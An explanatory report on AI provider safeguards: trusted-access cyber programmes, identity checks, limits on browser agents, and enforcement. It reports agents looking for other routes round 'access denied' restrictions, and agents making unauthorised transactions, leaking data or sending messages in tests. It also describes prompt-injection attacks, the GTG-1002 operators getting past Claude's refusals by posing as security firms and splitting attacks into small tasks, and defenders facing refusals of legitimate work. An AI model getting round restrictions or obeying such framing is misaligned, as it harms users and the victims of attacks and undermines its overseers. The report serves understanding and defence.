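OpenAI was checking identity documents before it had a cyber programme. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* dates the announcement of these checks to April 2025. For API customers, the check was organisation verification, which unlocks certain models and features and, unlike Daybreak, isn't specific to one kind of risky work.

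In February 2026 OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that monitoring software sent suspicious requests from users outside the programme to an older, less capable model. Legitimate researchers could avoid some of these restrictions by verifying their identity.

The programme grew in April, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for its most thoroughly vetted customers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that the company shouldn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to rely on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them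 over time.

OpenAI introduced Blue and Red on 10 August. Many defenders were still running into refusals from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). At first OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red. Access to Red, the most permissive tier, also depends on whether OpenAI judges an organisation suitable, so it is less automatic and objective than the system OpenAI described in April.

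The rules on account security changed several times. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to switch on Advanced Account Security, which still allowed passkeys stored in software (OpenAI, *Advanced Account Security*). OpenAI then announced that every individual member would need a hardware key from 1 September. On that day Yubico (2026), which makes such keys, announced that the requirement had taken effect, but OpenAI's current instructions give existing members until 1 October.

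### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in mid-April 2026. The first application form, *Cyber Use Case*, invited people to apply if the safeguards were blocking legitimate work. One researcher wrote on the security site AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked them in the morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon.

The programme had a single level of access until October, when Anthropic divided it into three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the current tiers:

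- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised penetration testing and writing exploits. It is open only to organisations, normally for up to 75 users, and Anthropic aims to answer in two weeks.
- **Specialized Access** covers attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, with permission. It allows up to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government.

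Red Team applicants need professional evidence beyond a passport. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. An in-house team must show that its employer runs a serious security programme, for example through an independent security certificate or a scheme, running for at least a year, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

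All three tiers include Claude Mythos models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and that only customers in trusted-access programmes can use Mythos. Mythos is no longer invitation-only. An independent researcher with a paid plan can now apply with a passport and a description of their work, but would get access with tighter safeguards than a professional red team.

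Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for selected organisations, move into Specialized Access without seeking approval again for current models. New applicants go through the review with the US government, so two organisations doing the same work may have to meet different entry requirements.

Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict work for clients, but in different ways. OpenAI lets Daybreak users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but doesn't let them offer security services to outsiders. It refers businesses that offer such services to a separate partner programme. Anthropic accepts applications from testing firms if their own staff operate Claude and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It has also begun accepting applications for some defensive products, provided customers can't direct the model or see its raw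 output.

If the travel firm wanted someone to attack its live website as a test, it probably couldn't qualify for Red Team Access itself, because it has no testing team. It could hire a testing firm, but under Anthropic's rules that firm would need both Red Team Access and approval for the service it sells.

Both companies have separate programmes for biology. Anthropic's is the Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't relax Claude's biological safeguards. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI also considers their governance and biosafety controls. A talented biologist working alone would therefore not qualify.

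### Does a verified user behave better?

The table compares what the programmes check before granting access.

| Programme | Identity | Work and record | Permission to test a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak, individual | Government ID | Intended use and trust signals | User's promise |
| Daybreak, organisation | Business check | Security capabilities and planned work | Organisation's promise |
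| Anthropic, Defense | Government ID, plus business details for organisations | Description of security work | User's promise |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Government ID and business details | Proof of professional work | In-house and government teams confirm that someone with authority approves each test |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Government ID and business details | Explanation of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow | Organisation must show it may test such systems |
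| OpenAI, life sciences | Existing service agreement | Governance and biosafety controls | Not applicable |

An identity check links an account to a person, and a hardware key makes it harder for a thief to take over that account. Neither shows what the person intends to do. For example, a penetration tester with a valid passport and a clean record could still attack a former employer.

An identity check can discourage abuse. After a ban, a person can open another email account in minutes, but it's much harder to get another passport. Someone who has given a provider their real name also has to worry that the police could find them. These deterrents don't work on an attacker who has a convincing false identity or doesn't fear prosecution.

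Someone's professional record is better evidence of how they will behave, because it shows they have done similar work before. Their employer can also supervise and discipline them. Anthropic requires Red Team applicants to state that they carry out background checks, and lets them add only people from the team named in the application. However, an applicant company's controls may be weaker in practice than it claims on the form.

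Permission to test a system is the most relevant thing to check, because the same attack can be legal on one website and a crime on another. A provider could check this by asking the user to place a code on the website, as companies that issue web security certificates do. OpenAI and Anthropic don't list this step among their requirements. They mostly rely on customers to test only what they have permission to test, and may withdraw access from those who don't.

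Even a good check admits some attackers and rejects some defenders, and making it stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 20 plan an attack and the rest are defenders. If the provider rejects 15 of the attackers and 5% of the defenders, five attackers get access and 499 defenders don't. This may be a good trade for a model that can write dangerous exploits but a poor one for a model that only helps people read malware, so it makes sense to require more evidence for higher tiers.

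It is hard to judge how many applicants these programmes approve or refuse. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, but it didn't say how many applicants it had approved or refused. In July, Anthropic warned in its *Cyber Verification Program* that it would "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked. Outsiders can't calculate an error rate from either statement, or tell how often verified users abuse their access.

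Verification can also go wrong. After correcting a technical fault in its checks, OpenAI removed Blue access from the affected individuals, apologised and asked them to apply again. Its notice doesn't make clear whether the fault had given access to people who should have failed the checks.

Checking people also does little to prevent an agent's own mistakes. An administrator might ask an agent to test one server, and the agent might follow a connection and attack another company's server. A record of the administrator's passport would help the provider find out who was responsible, but wouldn't stop the agent. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and advises customers to keep such agents away from sensitive systems and the open internet. Anthropic requires Red Team customers to declare that they control outbound network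 connections. Those controls could stop the attack on the second server if the organisation really has them.

Trusted-access programmes can also restrict the credentials that unattended agents use. An API key is a string of text that a program sends with its requests, and anyone who copies it can use it. In Anthropic's developer console, Red Team Access works only with API keys switched off. Defense Access allows keys that expire within seven days, but only until 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends that customers switch to a system in which software proves where it is running and receives short-lived credentials. This makes stolen credentials less useful, but it doesn't reduce the risk from a dishonest employee.

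### Identity checks for ordinary users

Anthropic can also ask ordinary subscribers to prove who they are. It had begun doing this for a few uses by April 2026, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. It then added identity checks to its privacy policy in a change published on 8 June and effective from 8 July, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*.

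The change applies to Free, Pro and Max accounts. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* exempts Team and Enterprise plans and the developer platform. The consumer policy therefore covers someone asking Claude for recipes on a free account, but not a sole trader who runs an agent through the API. Businesses can still face checks, since Anthropic verifies organisations that apply to its cyber programme.

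The policy says only that Anthropic may ask for verification "in certain circumstances". Techzine noted that Anthropic didn't explain what these were or what would happen to someone who refused. A subscriber therefore can't predict whether, for example, giving an agent more work will lead to a request for their passport.

Techzine suggested that Anthropic might have wanted the checks to restore two models after a US order in June excluded foreign nationals. The order can't explain why Anthropic wrote the policy, because Anthropic published the text the day before it released the models, but it may have given Anthropic another reason to use the checks. Techzine also mentioned an older concern, that foreign competitors copy Anthropic's models and use shared accounts to get around export restrictions.

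### Privacy and exclusion

Users prove their identity by giving up information that, unlike a password, they can't easily change if it leaks. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, Anthropic's policy covers images of identity documents, photos or videos of a user's face, and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements of the face.

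Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Persona holds users' identity documents and selfies and that Anthropic doesn't copy them. Anthropic can view the records when needed, for example to review an appeal, and says it doesn't use them to train its models. This limits how many companies store the images, but users still have to trust both.

Age checks can reveal much less. Anthropic says in *Age assurance on Claude* that another firm, Yoti, deletes the images once it has checked someone's age and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed. That would be enough for a service that only needs to know whether someone is an adult, but not for a programme that needs to recognise a banned user who applies again.

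Some honest people can't complete an identity check. Anthropic requires a physical, unexpired government photo ID and rejects digital IDs and temporary paper ones. A refugee without a passport or a researcher waiting for a replacement licence may have no acceptable document, even with a strong professional record.

The higher tiers exclude people who don't belong to an organisation. An independent researcher with twenty years' experience can apply for Blue or Defense Access, but not for Red or Red Team Access. A company that employed the same researcher could include them in its application. The rule lets a provider hold an organisation responsible, but some security research comes from people who work alone.

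Software passkeys don't meet Daybreak's requirement, and neither do two models of hardware key that OpenAI names. Someone who loses all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may permanently lose their account. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed, so an honest applicant may not know what to fix.

Access also depends on where people live. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reported that OpenAI was tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law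 enforcement customers.

These concerns are understandable, since a government could order a trustworthy company to share its tools. But a hospital in a country that Anthropic considers risky may need to defend itself against the same criminals as a hospital in the United States. The US government takes part in every Specialized Access review, so foreign operators of critical systems also depend partly on a government that isn't theirs. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad.

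OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and other support for people who protect essential services, in the United States and elsewhere. This could help a small hospital that can't afford Daybreak, but not one in a region where Daybreak is unavailable. Criminals can use open-weight models without an identity check, so defenders excluded from these programmes may face attackers who are less restricted than they are.

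## What limits are built into providers' own browser and computer-use agents?

Identity checks can't stop an agent from making mistakes while working for an honest user, so providers also build limits into their own agents. Suppose a man asks a browser agent to find him a cheaper electricity plan. The agent has to sign in to his supplier's website, read his past usage, compare offers on unfamiliar sites, and perhaps sign a contract and pay a deposit. It could choose the wrong plan, enter his bank details on a fake website, or obey instructions planted in an advert.

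Some limits on browser and computer-use agents are behaviors that the provider trains into the model or writes into its instructions. These usually hold, but the model can misjudge a situation or an attacker can mislead it. Other limits are product rules, which the app around the model enforces through a setting or an automatic check. These work even if the model has been fooled, but whoever controls the setting can relax them. A few limits are technical barriers that make an action impossible. For example, an agent can't leak a password it never receives.

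### Confirmation and supervision

OpenAI's current web agent for consumers uses a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent should ask the user before any action that is hard to reverse or creates a financial, legal or other real commitment. For example, it could compare electricity plans by itself but should ask before signing up for one.

Asking the user for confirmation seems to be mostly a learned behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains the model to take care with consequential actions and gives the deployed agent a written policy on when to ask. But the model won't ask if it fails to recognise, for example, that a button marked "Continue" commits the user to a twelve-month contract.

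Some confirmations depend less on the model's judgement. According to Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely*, Cowork can't permanently delete files until the user selects "Allow" in a permission prompt, which looks more like a product rule.

OpenAI has also required users to supervise an agent. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes "watch mode", which turned on when the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account. The app then paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. However, it could check only that someone was present, not whether they were reading.

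OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and now directs people to ChatGPT Work, which includes the cloud browser. The newer agent can keep working after the user closes their computer. It stops for sign-ins and confirmations but doesn't require anyone to watch it in between.

Anthropic lets users of its Chrome extension choose how closely to supervise. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes:

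- **Manually approve.** Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will use. Once the user approves, it works within the plan, but asks again before visiting other sites or taking sensitive actions such as downloading a file.
- **Automatically approve.** An automatic check reviews each action and blocks unsafe ones. If it keeps blocking actions, Claude goes back to asking permission for each step.
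- **Skip all approvals.** Claude doesn't pause to ask, and no automatic check reviews its actions.

By November 2026, the automatic mode was the default in the extension's Cowork side panel, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Users who never change this setting therefore rely mainly on software to review the agent's actions.

### Websites, logins and money

Claude in Chrome can't open adult sites or known piracy sites, and it needs the user's permission to open financial sites. During the 2025 pilot, Anthropic blocked financial sites entirely. The product enforces the blocklist, so it should hold even when a planted instruction has misled the model. But it covers only listed sites, and Anthropic admits it has probably missed some.

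By default, OpenAI's cloud browser asks the user before it visits any new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT check the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against.

Providers also train their agents to refuse certain tasks. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse to gamble or transfer money between accounts. In tests it refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 98% for the last version of Operator. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) also told users not to automate stock trading, and not to automate decisions about matters such as credit and housing without human involvement. Whether the agent carried out a request that broke these rules depended on its training and the product's other safeguards.

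It's less clear what Claude in Chrome will refuse. In August 2026, Anthropic's permissions guide barred it from making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails in every mode. The November safety page has a shorter list of barred actions, which includes investment transactions and bypassing captchas but not purchases. The page also makes users responsible for any purchases Claude makes for them. Anthropic may have lifted the ban on purchases or just shortened the list, so the man can't tell from these pages whether Claude would pay his deposit.

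OpenAI has loosened its limit on logins in ChatGPT's cloud browser. A July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users to keep to public websites that required no sign-in or payment. Notebookcheck reported in August that the browser could now handle logins. A separate model first checks the login request for signs of phishing. The user then types the password into a secure form, which sends it directly to the remote browser, so the agent's model never sees it.

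That is a technical barrier, but it protects only the password. The browser stays signed in to the account for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. If someone misleads the agent, it can't reveal the man's password, but it might still change his contract. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has also offered a "logged out mode", which lets ChatGPT act without account credentials. This protects the account much better, but in that mode the agent couldn't read the man's electricity usage.

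The cloud browser is also isolated from the user's own devices. It has its own cookies and can't use the passwords, open tabs or existing logins in the user's personal browser. Claude in Chrome works inside the browser the user already has, although Anthropic recommends using a separate profile without sensitive accounts.

Agents that operate a whole desktop are harder to isolate. Anthropic warns that no sandbox, or sealed-off environment, separates Claude from the user's applications. Claude asks before it uses each application, and Anthropic blocks investment and cryptocurrency apps by default. In the command-line version of Claude Code, Anthropic lets Claude view browsers and trading platforms but not operate them. Claude can only click in terminals, so a planted instruction can't make it type a destructive command there.

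Employers can add limits that their staff can't remove. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator can restrict the extension to approved sites or block particular ones. If an organisation has enabled HIPAA for health data, the extension is off by default and can't open any site until an owner permits it. An allowlist is a strong product rule because it blocks even harmful sites that nobody has identified yet, but it doesn't protect against instructions planted in emails if the company's webmail is on the list.

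### Which limits can a user switch off?

The table compares four agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Codex can also work in Chrome or operate desktop applications.

| Agent | Where it works | What the user can switch off | What stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Remote computer | Requests to visit new sites | Confirmation before consequential actions; separate cookies and logins |
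| Codex in Chrome | User's own Chrome profile | Requests to use websites | A request whenever it wants to use browser history |
| Codex computer use | Applications on the user's computer | Requests to use a particular application again | Possible requests before sensitive or disruptive actions |
| Claude in Chrome | User's own browser | Approval of each step; automatic checks on actions | Blocked sites; a list of forbidden actions; permission to enter sensitive information |

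Some limits in the last column are technical barriers, such as separate cookies, while others, such as the cloud browser's confirmations, depend largely on the model's behavior. OpenAI offers a Codex setting that turns off all requests for permission to use websites, but labels it "Elevated Risk".

Anthropic's guide also seems inconsistent. It says that in "Skip all approvals" mode, nothing automatically checks Claude's actions and Claude doesn't pause to ask, but it also says that Claude needs explicit permission in every mode to enter sensitive information or grant authorisations. A cautious user should probably assume that any permission requests in "Skip all approvals" mode depend on how the model tends to behave.

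### How often do agents ask when they should?

In a 2025 OpenAI test, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because the test counted many correct responses as failures. The agent did much better on the most serious actions, asking every time before it completed a financial transaction or changed permissions, and 99.9% of the time before it sent a high-stakes message.

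In 2026 OpenAI measured harmful outcomes in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. It made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. It ran the tests with and without the written confirmation policy that users get by default. The table shows how often harmful outcomes occurred for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

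| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. Astra made far fewer mistakes without the policy, so it had less room to improve, and the policy did not reduce its data leaks. Even with the policy, Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3%. The rate should be lower in ordinary use because real tasks are usually easier than these, but a person who lets an agent shop for them every day would still have reason to check its purchases.

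Agents can also try to get around a limit. OpenAI put its models in workplaces where they met a restriction, such as an "access denied" error, and counted how often they looked for another way to do what the restriction forbade. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the product's other safeguards. Still, the result is a good reason to prefer barriers the model cannot get around over warnings it is supposed to respect.

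With long-running agents, permission for one task can also carry over into the next. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that handle recurring work on their own cloud computers. OpenAI tested them on a series of related tasks in which the limits often changed without the user saying so. Moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into another, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches. In a separate test where it changed permissions explicitly, the agents adapted correctly in all 17 cases.

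### How often do hidden instructions mislead them?

In OpenAI's 2025 tests, how well ChatGPT agent resisted prompt injection depended on what the attacker wanted. It ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of the tests that used its visual browser, but resisted instructions to find private data and send it to an attacker only 67% of the time. These tests covered the model alone, without the product's filters and confirmations. Three months later, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, still called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem", Fortune reported.

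The newer results are much better. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write hidden instructions. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, and Sol resisted 96.23%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such figures measure success in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with OpenAI, using 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote code, used tools or operated computers. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. This is less inconsistent with the 99.79% figure than it looks. If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is:

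1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 3.1%

The rest of the gap is presumably because Gray Swan's attacks are harder or more varied. The figure for repeated attempts is often more relevant to users, since an attacker can plant as many instructions as they like.

OpenAI also tested dots against repeated attacks. In each of 100 runs, it sent them 500 simulated emails, 166 of them malicious, and no attack succeeded. However, 100 clean runs are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per run. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problem in the scenarios it retested. It launched dots with some known vulnerabilities still open, because exploiting them typically required a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

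Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeed against Claude in Chrome in its own tests, which combine techniques known to work. Such results can't show whether Claude or Astra is safer, because each company chose its own attacks and its own way of counting successes.

In 2025 the browser maker Brave found the same kind of security flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Atlas is already facing scams and jailbreaks*, Brave advises developers to keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and to get explicit consent before an agent opens a site or reads email. Brave competes with these products, but its advice is sensible. By default, OpenAI's cloud browser now separates agentic browsing from ordinary browsing and asks before opening a new site.

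### What do developers disclose?

OpenAI publishes unusually detailed results. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer and colleagues, collects public information on 30 agents, including chat agents, browser agents and agents for businesses. According to the index, developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of them, and 23 have no third-party testing. Only four have a system card (a report on safety and testing) for the agent itself. Developers report capability benchmark results for nine.

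A provider may test its agent and keep the results private, so these figures don't show that 25 agents went untested. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% had responded by publication. The missing results would still be a problem for a buyer comparing two agents.

The AI Agent Index also rates autonomy on a scale of up to five. It places browser agents, which give users limited opportunity to intervene during a task, at levels four and five, and chat agents at levels one to three. The Index describes products as they were around the end of 2025, before OpenAI introduced its cloud browser and Anthropic made automatic approval the default.

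Outsiders have also tested whether browser agents refuse malicious users. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (October 2025) reports that agents attempted nearly every request across 20 common kinds of abuse, including testing stolen payment cards and impersonating support staff. hCaptcha sells software that keeps bots off websites, so it benefits when agents look dangerous, and the products have changed since the test. But the test covers a risk that asking the user for confirmation can't address, because a criminal who asks an agent to test stolen cards will approve each purchase.

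### Why don't API customers get the same limits?

A business that uses a model through the API gets the model's trained behavior, but not the app the provider built around it. If a comparison website builds an electricity-switching agent on GPT-6 Astra, the website supplies the browser, stores the logins and decides which sites the agent may open. OpenAI's secure sign-in form and site permissions page are part of ChatGPT, so the website would have to build its own versions.

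Developers can also change some of these defaults. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* says they can write custom confirmation policies to suit their tolerance for risk. This is reasonable for a developer who is testing a checkout page with fake money and doesn't want the agent to stop before each purchase. But custom policies also let a careless company tell its agent to sign real contracts without asking.

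OpenAI's workplace tests give a rough idea of what happens when a developer leaves out the confirmation policy. The rate of harmful outcomes rose from 8.0% to 18.8% with Sol, but only from 3.0% to 3.4% with Astra. Customers who choose an older model to save money may therefore need the policy most.

API customers may also be on a different model. In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a model based on o3, with extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse, but kept the API version on the older GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2025).

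Some protections still cover API customers because they run on the provider's servers. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra with tools for signs that the model is acting against its user's or OpenAI's intentions. A monitor can catch an agent that disables security software, but it may be unable to detect that an agent chose a two-year contract when the comparison website's customer wanted a one-year contract, since only the website can ask the customer.

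### Do people read the prompts?

People often complain that frequent confirmation requests get users into the habit of clicking "Allow" without reading. There is little public data on how users of these agents respond, but the complaint is plausible. If an agent asks 30 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful request about once a month. Few people would still be reading carefully after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones.

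A high approval rate alone wouldn't prove that users are careless, because someone who approves 98% of requests may have an agent that is nearly always right. A better test would be to insert harmful requests at random, without carrying them out, and count how many the user rejects. Comparing people who get three requests a day with people who get thirty would be even more useful.

Product settings let users avoid permission prompts. Claude in Chrome's prompt includes an option to always allow actions on a site, and OpenAI offers a similar option for each application that Codex uses. A person who is tired of being asked can use this option once to allow every later action there, although Claude should still ask before downloading files, entering sensitive information or granting authorisations. In Cowork's automatic mode, the safety check also skips any connected tool that the user has set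 to "Always allow", unless the tool's maker has marked it as destructive.

Providers have reason to limit how often their agents ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card includes tests for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", so OpenAI also treats asking too often as a fault. Anthropic's plan approval replaces many small decisions with one larger one. A user can probably judge a list of four electricity websites better than forty separate clicks, though the plan doesn't show what the agent will find on those sites.

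Automatic review goes further by letting a second model make most decisions. Software can review actions at any hour without getting bored. OpenAI tested its reviewer, Auto-review, on dots by altering records of real work so that an action became forbidden, for example by deleting the part of a message that had authorised it. The reviewer generally did well, but was somewhat weaker when it was unclear whether the user had given permission. Asking the user helps most in those cases, because the user knows what they meant.

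## Can providers detect and stop violations?

Confirmation prompts and blocked websites protect users from an agent's mistakes, but they do little against a user who wants to cause harm. To stop that user, the provider has to notice the violation and cut off the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). But in several cases it has described, Anthropic stepped in only after the harm had begun, and at least one banned operator returned within days.

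### From a flag to a ban

Suppose a man has an agent message thousands of pensioners, pretending to be their bank. Anthropic explains its process in several places, including Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, which covers its investigators, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Short of going to court, the company would respond roughly like this:

1. A safeguard classifier blocks or flags some of the man's requests. Anthropic also gets leads from its own staff, user reports, partner companies and public sources.
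2. An investigator reviews what he was doing and how, and tries to work out who he is.
3. Anthropic warns him, slows down or limits his access, suspends him, or closes his account.
4. Anthropic may share what it found with the authorities, other AI companies and businesses whose services he used.
5. If Anthropic has banned him, he can appeal.

Software probably makes most ban decisions without an investigator reviewing the account. Anthropic banned an average of about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, far more than a team of investigators could examine one by one.

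Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to take any measure in step 3 if it suspects a violation. The company can therefore act quickly against an agent that can send thousands of messages an hour, but it is also more likely to make mistakes.

Providers report child sexual abuse material to the authorities more routinely than other violations. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such cases, in the first half of 2026. About 84% of them came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A fraudulent message or a hacking attempt usually has no fingerprint on file, so the provider has to judge what the user is doing.

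### What providers publish

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals. The table draws on Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and later editions of the same transparency page (August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026). The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* relays the appeal figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
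|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last period. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise or break the total down by reason, and the total includes people who signed up from unsupported countries. One operator can also hold thousands of accounts, so the figures don't show how many people misused Claude, let alone how many misused it as an agent.

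Threat reports describe individual cases in more detail. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases, including deceptive job schemes and a likely scam operation in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams and covert influence campaigns, and Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) also mentions fake legal services. Many of the people in these cases used ChatGPT to help with schemes they could have run without it.

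Anthropic's cases involve AI agents more often. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic's next report with that title (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. In the same report, Anthropic notes that Google has published a tracker of attempts to copy AI models through their outputs.

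In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had used Claude Code. The share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

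Providers choose which cases to publish and how to describe them. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", and Guru and colleagues picked accounts with enough detail to analyse. Neither source can include violations that nobody noticed. Providers also have reasons to publish cases that make their investigators look capable, their models powerful or their competitors dishonest. The reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not of how common they are or what share of them providers catch.

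### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

One case shows how enforcement works against a skilled attacker and how hard it is for outsiders to check the provider's account of events. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and later attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them.

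People chose the targets and built software that ran Claude as an agent. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), gives an example in which Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

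Claude's training to refuse such work didn't stop the group. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Anthropic's monitoring detected the activity only after it had gone on for some time. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. It didn't say when the campaign began or how many break-ins happened before it noticed, so outsiders can't tell how late the detection was.

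Other experts doubted parts of this account. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the attackers' computer addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. He also pointed to the low success rate, which he thought might be due to Claude's tendency to produce false results. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts about how much Claude had done alone.

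*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont saying the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of using "dubious studies" to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

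Anthropic also first claimed that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. When members of Congress asked Anthropic and Google to testify about such attacks, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "partially autonomous", which is fair because people approved the main steps.

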